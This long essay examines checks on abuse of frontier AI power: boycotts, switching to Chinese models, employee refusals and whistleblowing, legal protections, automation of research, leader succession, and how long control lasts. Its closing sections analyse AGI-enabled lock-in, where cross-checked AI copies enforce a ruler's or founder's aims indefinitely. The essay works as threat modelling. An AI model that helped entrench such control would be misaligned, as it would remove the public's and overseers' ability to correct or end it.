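When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT in protest. American uninstalls of the app nearly quadrupled from one day to the next, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

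The protest was small compared with OpenAI's business. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent on the Saturday of the announcement, but after a few days they were only 2 percent below the level of a week earlier. Its mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott a rounding error and said ChatGPT's share of the American market for AI apps had already fallen from 69 to 45 percent in the year before the protest.

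OpenAI still changed course. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company should not have rushed the Pentagon deal and said he would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The uninstalls came with thousands of one-star reviews and a lot of public criticism, so the loss of users and the complaints probably both influenced the decision, though the figures don't show how much each contributed.

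Business customers behaved differently. The government was pressing them to leave Anthropic, and at first this seemed to be working. Anthropic's lawyer told Judge Lin that many customers had voiced doubts and that a financial services firm had paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. A week later, several of the largest American companies told Axios that they were not changing their contracts. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) also cited data showing a surge in businesses choosing Anthropic for their first AI contract. One reason customers stayed was switching costs. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe had not expected the tool to get "so sticky". Switching costs make it hard for customers to punish a company, and for a government to use customers against it.

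### The move to Chinese models

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June gave even satisfied customers a reason to leave, because it showed them that the model could disappear overnight. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in an open letter, *Open platforms beat power plays*, that the episode was speeding up efforts by businesses and countries to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that shares in Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, rose by more than 30 percent on the next trading day, after it released the model.

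The best public figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. According to Taboga, the share of its tokens processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July, Chinese models processed a record 58 percent of the tokens American companies used on the platform.

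The June order can't have started this shift. Chinese models led OpenRouter for the 30th week in a row in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so their lead began about six weeks before the order. Price explains much of the shift. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, and Fable 5 cost $50. The order may have added to the shift, but nobody has separated its effect from that of price.

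OpenRouter's figures also overstate how many customers have left American companies, because they leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and businesses that buy from the developers or large cloud companies. OpenRouter's users are untypical because they can switch models very easily. Even on OpenRouter, the four American companies' closed models processed nearly 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, because the whole market had grown quickly. Yicai Global notes that Chinese models earn relatively little from their traffic, and that their foreign rivals remain strong in high-value work.

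Some customers instead tried to persuade the government to lift the order. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The government lifted the order only after winning concessions from Anthropic.

### People and governments abroad

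Foreign users of American AI cannot vote in US elections, and most own no shares in the companies, so being able to leave matters more to them than to Americans. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries had access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the June order. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told him that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

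After the order, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. That would reduce its dependence on Anthropic but not on the US government, which soon asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people told CNBC in July that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest American models, although a White House official said the administration did not approve companies' releases. Competition among American companies protects foreigners from any one company much more than it protects them from the US government.

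Foreign governments have more ways to restrain an American company than to restrain the US government. They can fine the company, keep it out of their markets, question its local staff and sue it. They usually can't sue the US government in their own courts over its official acts, because international law gives states immunity. They can threaten it with trade retaliation or withhold something the United States needs, such as ASML's machines, but many rely on American military protection and would hesitate to do either. Nationalizing a leading AI company would therefore leave foreigners with fewer ways to challenge it.

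A country can also build its own models. South Korea has launched a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language ones. Few countries can afford to keep up with the leaders, but even a weaker domestic model limits what a foreign supplier can demand. Open-weight models have the same effect.

Chinese open-weight models give foreigners a cheaper alternative to American ones, and The Cairo Review argues that each American intervention makes them more attractive. Neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off a downloaded copy. Users who send their data to a Chinese company's servers have less protection, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Even a downloaded copy may contain censorship or a hidden loyalty from its training. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing later models. The Cairo Review lists restrictions on overseas access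 among the steps Beijing might take before seizing a company. Foreign users would keep their existing copies, but these would fall further behind with each new release.

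## Employees who refuse, resign or speak out

An AI developer loses some revenue when a customer leaves, but when a researcher leaves, it loses work it may not be able to replace. Researchers who stay can refuse a task or tell outsiders about it.

Brookings' *Researchers United*, written by a venture capitalist, cites an AI expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but standout researchers can still earn $5 million a year or more. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. Staff may also be the only people who could notice abuse of an unreleased model. A plan that takes hundreds of people can't go ahead unless most of them are willing to work on it.

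### When refusal works

A collective refusal succeeds when:

share of staff who refuse > share the employer can replace in time

An employer can replace employees who refuse or resign by hiring, moving staff from other projects or automating their work. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 researchers to finish a model in six months and could replace 200 of them in that time. The work goes ahead if 150 refuse, but if 300 refuse, the laboratory is 100 people short and has to delay or give in. If it had two years, it might be able to replace 500, and 300 refusals would no longer force it to do either.

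The share includes only people needed for the task. If 20 people know how to run the training and nobody else could learn in time, a handful of them could have more effect by refusing or resigning than 300 of their colleagues.

Employees also have to guess whether colleagues will join them. Someone who refuses alone may lose their job and change nothing, so many people who would join a large revolt won't start one. Open letters help because they show staff how many colleagues agree with them.

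An employer may also give in to a much smaller group if avoiding resignations and bad publicity matters more to it than the disputed work. This probably happened at Google in 2018.

### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of Google's 85,000 or so employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and about a dozen resigned. Google could easily have replaced those who left, but it decided not to renew the contract, which was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

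Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Palantir took over the contract, so the work continued without Google. In February 2025, Google removed its promise from its published principles, less than seven years after making it. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, had also lost an earlier safeguard. When its founders sold it to Google in 2014, they obtained a ban on military use and an independent ethics board, which met once.

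Staff tried again in 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the demands the Pentagon was making of Anthropic. About 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google signed it at first, according to The Decoder. By 10 March nearly 900 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of both companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

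Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned after the company signed a Pentagon contract. Staff protests probably added to the customer pressure that led Sam Altman to promise changes to the deal.

Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in April. It says that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, lawyers interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought the Pentagon was not obliged to respect those limits. Google also has to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May.

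Those 1,000 people were about half a percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, compared with nearly 5 percent of Google's workforce in 2018. But the comparison exaggerates how much opposition shrank, because many staff did not know about the deal. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened tech workers generally. In 2024 Google also fired 50 employees who protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

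Google had more to lose by refusing a Pentagon contract than it did in 2018, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the government had just punished Anthropic for rejecting them. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He appealed to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and drafted limits for government contracts, but says nobody evaluated them. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned in protest, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that several others had left or were leaving. Nothing suggests that Google changed the contract as a result.

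DeepMind staff in Britain have turned to unions, two of which applied to a government arbitration committee on 12 November for a ballot on recognition (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Organisers say they want employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). But if the unions win recognition through this procedure, British law requires Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so it could refuse to discuss military contracts.

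Some members have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop making major improvements to Gemini but keep doing minor work to avoid detection. Managers would find a hidden refusal harder to defeat by hiring, because they wouldn't know whom to replace, but the public would get no warning.

### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

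About 97 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board resigned, and no company could replace that many people in time. They also risked little, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that their letter grew from about 500 names to more than 700 in a day, and that several executives signed it. Hesitant employees could see that nearly everyone else had joined.

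The staff used this power to defeat the board, the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Many of them liked Altman, and many also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees who share in a company's success may be more willing to defend its leader against the board than to oppose a leader who endangers the public.

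### A letter that the bosses signed

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories argued that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stopped any one company or country from slowing down alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed the statement, puts the number of signatories at about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*.

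Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed the letter, so it was not a revolt. It asked the government to act, and no signatory promised to stop work if the government did nothing. Its main use was to show governments and competitors that many people inside the industry wanted the option of slowing down. In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the pace. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, though policymakers' reactions were mixed.

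### Refusing a government

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Less than seven months later the project tested its first bomb.

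Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, but others protested from inside. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making the terms of surrender public. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Google's staff, by contrast, were able to publish their protest letters.

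A government can also bring in substitutes that companies don't have. In August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers, most of the country's total, went on an illegal strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and dismissed more than 11,000 who did not. At first, supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept about half of flights running. The government accepted years of disruption rather than give in.

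Refusal works only if many people take part, but one person can expose a secret, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 with the NSA's telephone records programme. He has lived in Russia ever since and faces American charges that carry up to 30 years in prison. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had earlier raised concerns about the agency through official channels and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010 and dropped them a year later in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason he did not rely on official channels.

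More recent resignations have embarrassed the government more than they have slowed it. In February 2025, 21 technology workers resigned together from the US DOGE Service, a White House unit that was cutting federal agencies, and wrote that they would not help put Americans' sensitive data at risk. The unit carried on, although it had lost about a third of the staff it inherited from an earlier unit.

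That same month, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The acting chief prosecutor, Danielle Sassoon, refused and resigned, as did at least six other prosecutors. The department needed only one lawyer willing to sign the request, and it found one. Sassoon's resignation letter accused the department of offering to drop the case in return for help with immigration enforcement, which the department denied. In April the judge dismissed the charges permanently, so the government could not threaten to revive them. The prosecutors could not save the case, but they probably helped the judge limit how the government could use it.

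### What the law allows

Company employees in the United States have more freedom to refuse and speak out than federal employees do, although leaving can cost them a lot of money.

| | Federal employees | AI company employees |
|---|---|---|
| Striking | A crime, with up to a year and a day in prison | Legal, but a strike over the company's customers may have no protection |
| Refusing an order | The law protects civilians if obeying would be illegal; soldiers risk a court-martial if the order was lawful | California protects them if obeying would be illegal; otherwise the company can usually dismiss them |
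| Resigning | Civilians can leave at any time, but soldiers cannot | They can leave at any time, but lose shares that have not vested |
| Telling the press a secret | Prison, if the information is classified | Dismissal and a lawsuit, and sometimes prosecution for stealing trade secrets |
| Telling officials | Protected through approved channels | Protected in some cases, depending on the job and the danger |

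A federal employee's position often depends on a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have generally refused to review them too. An official may therefore lose a clearance, and with it a career, without a judge deciding whether that was fair. The Espionage Act, the main law against leaks, does not allow defendants to argue that the public needed to know.

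Intelligence staff can take a complaint to the congressional intelligence committees or to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. An inspector general who received a complaint about the president's own misuse of AI would therefore depend on the president for their job.

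Company employees can also have financial reasons not to resign. A researcher with $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $3 million by resigning after one year. Foreign staff who resign may also lose the right to stay in the country. Those on the H-1B, a common US work visa, usually have no more than 60 days to find a new employer or leave.

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers said departing employees could lose their vested shares, which they already owned, unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, though he estimated that his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

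California's SB 53 bars the developers it covers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something odd in a model's training data might not qualify. Protected employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate, but the law does not cover talking to journalists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

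An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. It would cover someone who reported a chief executive's illegal order, but secretly training a model to be loyal to one person may break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap by protecting employees and contractors in every state who report serious dangers from AI. No employment contract could remove the protection.

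Nationalizing an AI company would weaken its employees' position. They would probably lose the right to strike, and many would need clearances to keep working. But the government would find it hard to keep them, since most federal salaries are capped below $200,000. In the first months after a takeover, mass resignation might therefore be a stronger check on a government than on a company, though only while the work still depended on those employees.

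### When AI does the research

AI already does a large share of the work at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio at 19 to one in research teams. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

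These figures do not mean that Anthropic could lose most of its researchers without slowing down. METR (2026) estimates how much extra research comes from extra code, based on the share of their time researchers used to spend coding and how easily code can replace their other work. If coding took 30 percent of their time, then in the simplest case eight times as much code gives 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times as much research. If code is only half as good a substitute, it gives about 1.8 times as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

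Senior staff may have more leverage for now because of the work that still needs people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic's managers increasingly hire for judgement and autonomy, and the share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent between early 2025 and 2026. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers had hired fewer people because of AI. Junior staff are therefore losing leverage first, while the experts who direct the agents are harder to replace than before.

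How long this lasts depends on whether AI learns to choose good research questions. Clark describes an experiment in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. It managed the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed and rejected both attempts. Newer models are stronger, and Clark reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, although people had chosen those problems.

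Brookings expected the power of AI staff to keep growing as the technology grew more powerful. Lovely expects it to disappear once AI can do all of the research, because companies could then replace their scarcest workers with chips. Lovely's argument is stronger, because employees' power depends on how hard they are to replace, not on how important their product is. Staff could still gain power for a while if the remaining human tasks become more valuable before AI takes them over.

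Automation would weaken leaks as well as refusals. If each person who knows about an abuse has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^n, where n is the number of people. The invented figures below illustrate how that chance could fall as AI takes over a laboratory's work.

| Researchers still needed | Share the employer can replace in time | Refusals needed | Chance that someone speaks out |
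|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 201 | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 50% | 151 | 95% |
| 30 | 90% | 28 | 26% |

Employees do not decide independently, since the fear of prison or of losing their shares could silence all 30 at once. Choosing them for their loyalty would further lower the chance that any of them speaks out. Their employer could also use AI to search their messages for signs of dissent.

A company and a government would both gain from replacing employees with AGI, but the government would probably gain more because it could replace many of its officials and soldiers too. It would also no longer have to match the salaries that now make scarce researchers hard to keep.

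Lovely urges employees to use their leverage while they have it. What they ask for matters because only some concessions would outlast their jobs. DeepMind's union supporters want both a right to refuse projects and an independent body to oversee the company's ethics. Once AI does the researchers' work, a right to refuse would protect people's consciences but stop very little. An oversight body with access to the models and the power to block a project could still function with no researchers left, provided Google could not abolish it.

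## Succession and how long control lasts

Even if employees, courts and voters all fail to stop an abusive leader, the leader's control eventually ends. Every ruler and company founder so far has been mortal, and most lose control well before they die. The total harm an abusive leader does depends on how long they keep control.

If control has the same chance of ending every year, it lasts on average:

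average duration in years = 1 / chance of ending each year

If a leader's abuse does 10 units of harm a year, the expected total is 40 units when the leader has a 25 percent chance of losing control each year, 200 units when the chance is 5 percent, and 1,000 units when it is 1 percent. Lowering the yearly chance from 25 to 24 percent adds only two months to the leader's expected time in control, but lowering it from 2 to 1 percent adds 50 years. Closing off one of the last ways to remove a leader who is already very hard to remove can therefore multiply the harm.

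### How control passes to someone else

In democracies, control usually changes hands according to rules. Baturo's *Cursus Honorum* (2016) covers 1,501 national leaders who held office between 1960 and 2010. Of the leaders in democracies, 39 percent resigned, 22 percent lost an election and 22 percent left because of term limits. In dictatorships, 28 percent fell in a coup, 7 percent fell in a revolt or civil war, and 9 percent died in office. About a third of dictators left peacefully.

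Term limits work only if leaders obey them. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* counts 106 attempts by leaders to extend their own rule between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 succeeded. Leaders who succeeded stayed in power about 10.8 more years on average, longer than leaders who had come to power in a coup. Leaders mostly try this when they expect to succeed, so the high success rate is weak evidence of what would happen in an established democracy.

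Dictators can pass power to a relative or let a ruling party choose the next leader. One party governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000, and for most of that time each president served a single six-year term and picked the party's next candidate. Under that system, an ambitious politician never had to wait more than six years for another chance at the presidency.

A company's board normally appoints the next chief executive, and 60 percent of the chief executives that large, medium and small listed American companies hired in 2025 came from inside. A founder with most of the shareholder votes can also leave them to heirs or agree to sell the whole company, and the public has no say in either decision.

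### Why naming an heir is dangerous

The economist Gordon Tullock described a problem that faces any ruler without a fixed succession rule. Naming an heir gives the heir a motive to remove the ruler and makes it easier for the heir to gather supporters. If the ruler names nobody, officials cannot expect the next ruler to reward their loyalty, so they prepare for a fight, and some may strike first. Tullock thought that inheritance by the eldest son eased both difficulties because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait.

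In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

| Who inherits | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
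| Whoever the elite elects | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Some of this difference probably comes from timing. Inheritance by the eldest son spread gradually, reaching every surviving European monarchy by 1801, and monarchs were becoming safer over time anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell allowed for this trend and for the growth of parliaments, and still found a substantially lower risk of deposition under the eldest-son rule. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises a later book on 27 European monarchies, which found fewer civil wars at succession under the same rule.

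A good succession rule spares a country a lot of violence, but it also lets bad rulers stay in power longer. The kings whose eldest sons inherited reigned more than twice as long as those whose brothers inherited.

Company founders have much less to fear from an heir. Courts protect their shares, so an impatient son or deputy cannot simply take them, and founders can usually rewrite their wills. A frustrated deputy can also take a job elsewhere. A founder can therefore choose a successor early and train them for years, which makes it easier to keep the company on the same course after the founder is gone.

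### How long leaders last

Published figures on length of rule measure different things. Abandoned Footnotes' *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012), a blog post based on more than 3,000 spells in office since 1840, estimates how long it takes for half of leaders to leave office. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* covers 280 dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 and separates the fall of a dictator from the fall of the regime, meaning the rules that decide which group can supply the leaders. For chief executives who left in 2025, Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) covers large, medium and small listed companies in the United States, and Chen's *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (2026) covers 500 of the largest.

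| Who | Length | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders under competitive elections | About 2 years | Half have gone | Abandoned Footnotes |
| Dictators | About 7 years | Average time until removal | Geddes and colleagues |
| Absolute monarchs | About 12 years | Half have gone | Abandoned Footnotes |
| Dictatorial regimes | 14 years | Half have fallen | Geddes and colleagues |
| Chief executives, 500 large companies | 6.2 years | Half of those leaving in 2025 had served less | Chen |
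| Chief executives, 1,500 companies | 8.5 years; 11.3 in technology | Average for those leaving in 2025 | Spencer Stuart |
| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | 22 years so far | Time since he founded it | |
| Elon Musk at SpaceX | 24 years so far | Time since he founded it | |

An ordinary chief executive therefore lasts about as long as a dictator, and rather longer than most elected leaders. The company averages are not very stable. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026) puts the worldwide average at 10.0 years for the first quarter of 2026, up from 6.6 a year earlier. The averages also leave out chief executives still in office, including Zuckerberg and Musk.

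Most founders do not last as long as those two. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American startups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. Investors replaced many of them. The founders who keep control are mostly those whose companies did well enough for them to demand extra votes, and a leading AI company is likely to have such founders.

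Geddes and colleagues found that when a dictator lost power, the regime survived about half the time, and that fewer than a quarter of these changes of leader led to democracy. The fate of former dictators helps explain why so many cling to power. In regimes built around one person, 69 percent of leaders went into exile, went to prison or died soon after losing office, compared with 37 percent in regimes run by a ruling party.

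A chief executive normally has much less reason than a dictator to resist leaving. The 64 chief executives who left large American companies in 2025 had earned an average of $155.9 million during their time in charge. But one who had used AGI to commit serious crimes would expect prison, and might fight just as hard to stay.

### What changes when a leader dies

Leaders often lose power because things are going badly, so comparing a country before and after a change of leader can mislead. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the economy had no obvious effect on when they died. It compares economic growth in the five years before and after each death.

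Economic growth changed more after these leaders' deaths than it normally does in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, roughly the gap between an average leader and one in the top sixth, adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. The effect came from dictatorships, where it was about 2.1 points, and was strongest in those without parties or a legislature. They could not detect any effect in democracies.

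Income per person in China grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 percent a year after he died in 1976. Over 20 years, the first rate would raise incomes by about 40 percent and the second would more than triple them. Mao's death allowed his successors to abandon policies he had defended, though it did not cause all of the change. Growth in Mozambique changed just as sharply after President Samora Machel died in 1986.

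These leaders' deaths did not improve economic growth on average, as some countries did better afterwards and others did worse. A leader's death makes a change of course possible, which matters most to people living under a bad ruler whom nobody can remove. The study measured growth, which is a poor guide to repression. It found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though wars were too rare for a reliable test.

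### If a founder died, quarrelled or sold

Founders who hold most of the votes in their companies face fewer limits there than most presidents face in a democracy, so their deaths could change a great deal. The effects would vary by company.

Meta told investors in its 2012 prospectus that if Zuckerberg controlled the company when he died, control could pass to a successor he had chosen. Zuckerberg could also sell about a third of his stock and still hold a majority of the votes.

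Musk's heirs might share control of SpaceX, because his shares keep their extra votes when they pass to relatives. He has at least 14 children. If 14 heirs split his 82 percent of the votes equally, each would have less than 6 percent, and nine would have to vote together for a majority. If he left everything to one trust, its trustees could control SpaceX, and with it xAI's models, for decades.

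Anthropic's founders hold their votes jointly, so a quarrel could leave control with fewer of them before ending it. If four of the seven left their holding company, the other three would keep the whole 50.1 percent. If each founder had a 5 percent chance a year of dying or leaving and nobody replaced them, it would take about 22 years on average for fewer than three to remain, and half of all dictatorships end sooner than that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still dismiss the chief executive during that time, if it kept its powers.

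A founder usually cannot sell control without selling the company. At SpaceX, for example, a buyer of Musk's shares would get only one vote per share, so anyone who wanted his power would have to buy the whole company. Musk's purchase of xAI through SpaceX shows how fast a whole AI developer can change owners. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it has fewer reasons to stop an American one.

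Rupert Murdoch's family shows how courts and living heirs can frustrate a founder's plans. His family trust would have given four of his children an equal say over Fox and News Corp after his death. He tried to change it so that his son Lachlan would have sole control and keep the companies' conservative outlook. A Nevada official who hears inheritance cases rejected the change in December 2024. Lachlan won control nine months later, after a settlement that paid each of the other three about $1.1 billion.

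### How AGI could stop control from ending

Leaders have always had to rely on people with their own aims to carry out their wishes after they die. Those people reinterpret the wishes, neglect them, or drop them, as Mao's successors did. An AI that did this work would not age, want the leader's job or need a reward from the next ruler. It would also free a ruler from Tullock's problem, because officials would no longer need to prepare for a succession fight.

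*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that an institution which already had overwhelming economic and military power could use AGI to pursue the same aims for millions of years or more. A government or company could store a description of its aims in many digital copies and compare them to correct errors. Because no written text can settle every future case, it could also store an AI that understands the aims and consult it when something new comes up. Other AI systems could check the working copies of this AI for drift and restore an earlier version of any that had changed. Robots and software would enforce the decisions.

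The argument assumes that developers will learn to make AI reliably pursue the aims they intend, and that no outside power is strong enough to interfere. Holden Karnofsky, another supporter of the idea, has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he calls his main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*.

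Control could be disastrous without lasting nearly that long. The longest-serving of Baturo's 1,501 leaders held office for just under 52 years. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that Cameroon's Paul Biya, now 93, has been president for nearly 44 years. Old age limits how long such leaders can rule, but an AI that enforced their aims for even one more century would remove that limit.

### Would this be easier for a state or a company?

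A company would find it easier than a government to set up an AI that carries out its leader's wishes after death. The company writes the rules its models follow, and founders already have votes with no end date. The law also has ways to carry out a dead person's wishes, such as trusts and foundations. Delaware requires company directors to be human, so a founder could not leave a board seat to an AI, but could choose directors who had promised to follow the AI's advice.

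Keeping control would be harder for a company, since a court or a government could order it to retrain the AI. No higher domestic authority could give a state that order. An elected president's successor, however, can revoke most of the president's orders on the first day and retrain the government's AI. A president who wanted to rule past the end of a term, or to leave an AI in charge, would first have to get around the election or the term limit. An obedient army might make this possible, and the country's courts could not then undo it.

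The comparison therefore depends on how likely each leader is to make control permanent, as well as on how long each usually keeps it. In an invented example, a president who abuses AGI would normally leave after four years but has a 10 percent chance of making control permanent, while a founder would normally stay for 25 years and has a 5 percent chance.

| | Expected duration if "permanent" means 100 years | If it means 1,000 years |
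|---|---|---|
| President | 13.6 years | 103.6 years |
| Founder | 28.8 years | 73.8 years |

If lock-in is impossible or brief, founders are the greater worry, because their control already has no end date and lasts longer on average than a president's. If lock-in could last for many centuries, a president's control lasts longer on average. The most important question is then who is likelier to achieve lock-in, and a state's army and legal authority probably give it the advantage.

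### Rivals, revolts and faulty AI

Critics reply that something would still end such control, because a small yearly risk adds up. If rivals, rebels and technical faults together had a 1 percent chance of ending control each year, control would have less than an even chance of lasting 70 years. For control to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.07 percent.

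Rivals are probably the strongest of these threats. As long as several companies and countries have similar AI, none of them can impose its aims on the others, and one that keeps following a dead founder's plans may fall behind competitors that adapt. *The Mortality of Companies*, a 2015 study of more than 25,000 listed American companies, found that about half disappear within roughly a decade of listing, mostly because another company buys them. A state is harder to buy or bankrupt, and a nuclear-armed one is very hard to conquer. Competition therefore threatens a company more than a state, unless the company already has a decisive lead.

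A revolt is less likely to succeed against a ruler who no longer needs many people's labour, and even a successful revolt might not end the abuse. In Geddes and colleagues' data, fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes. Rebels who seized the government would also seize its AI, and might retrain it to obey them rather than switch it off.

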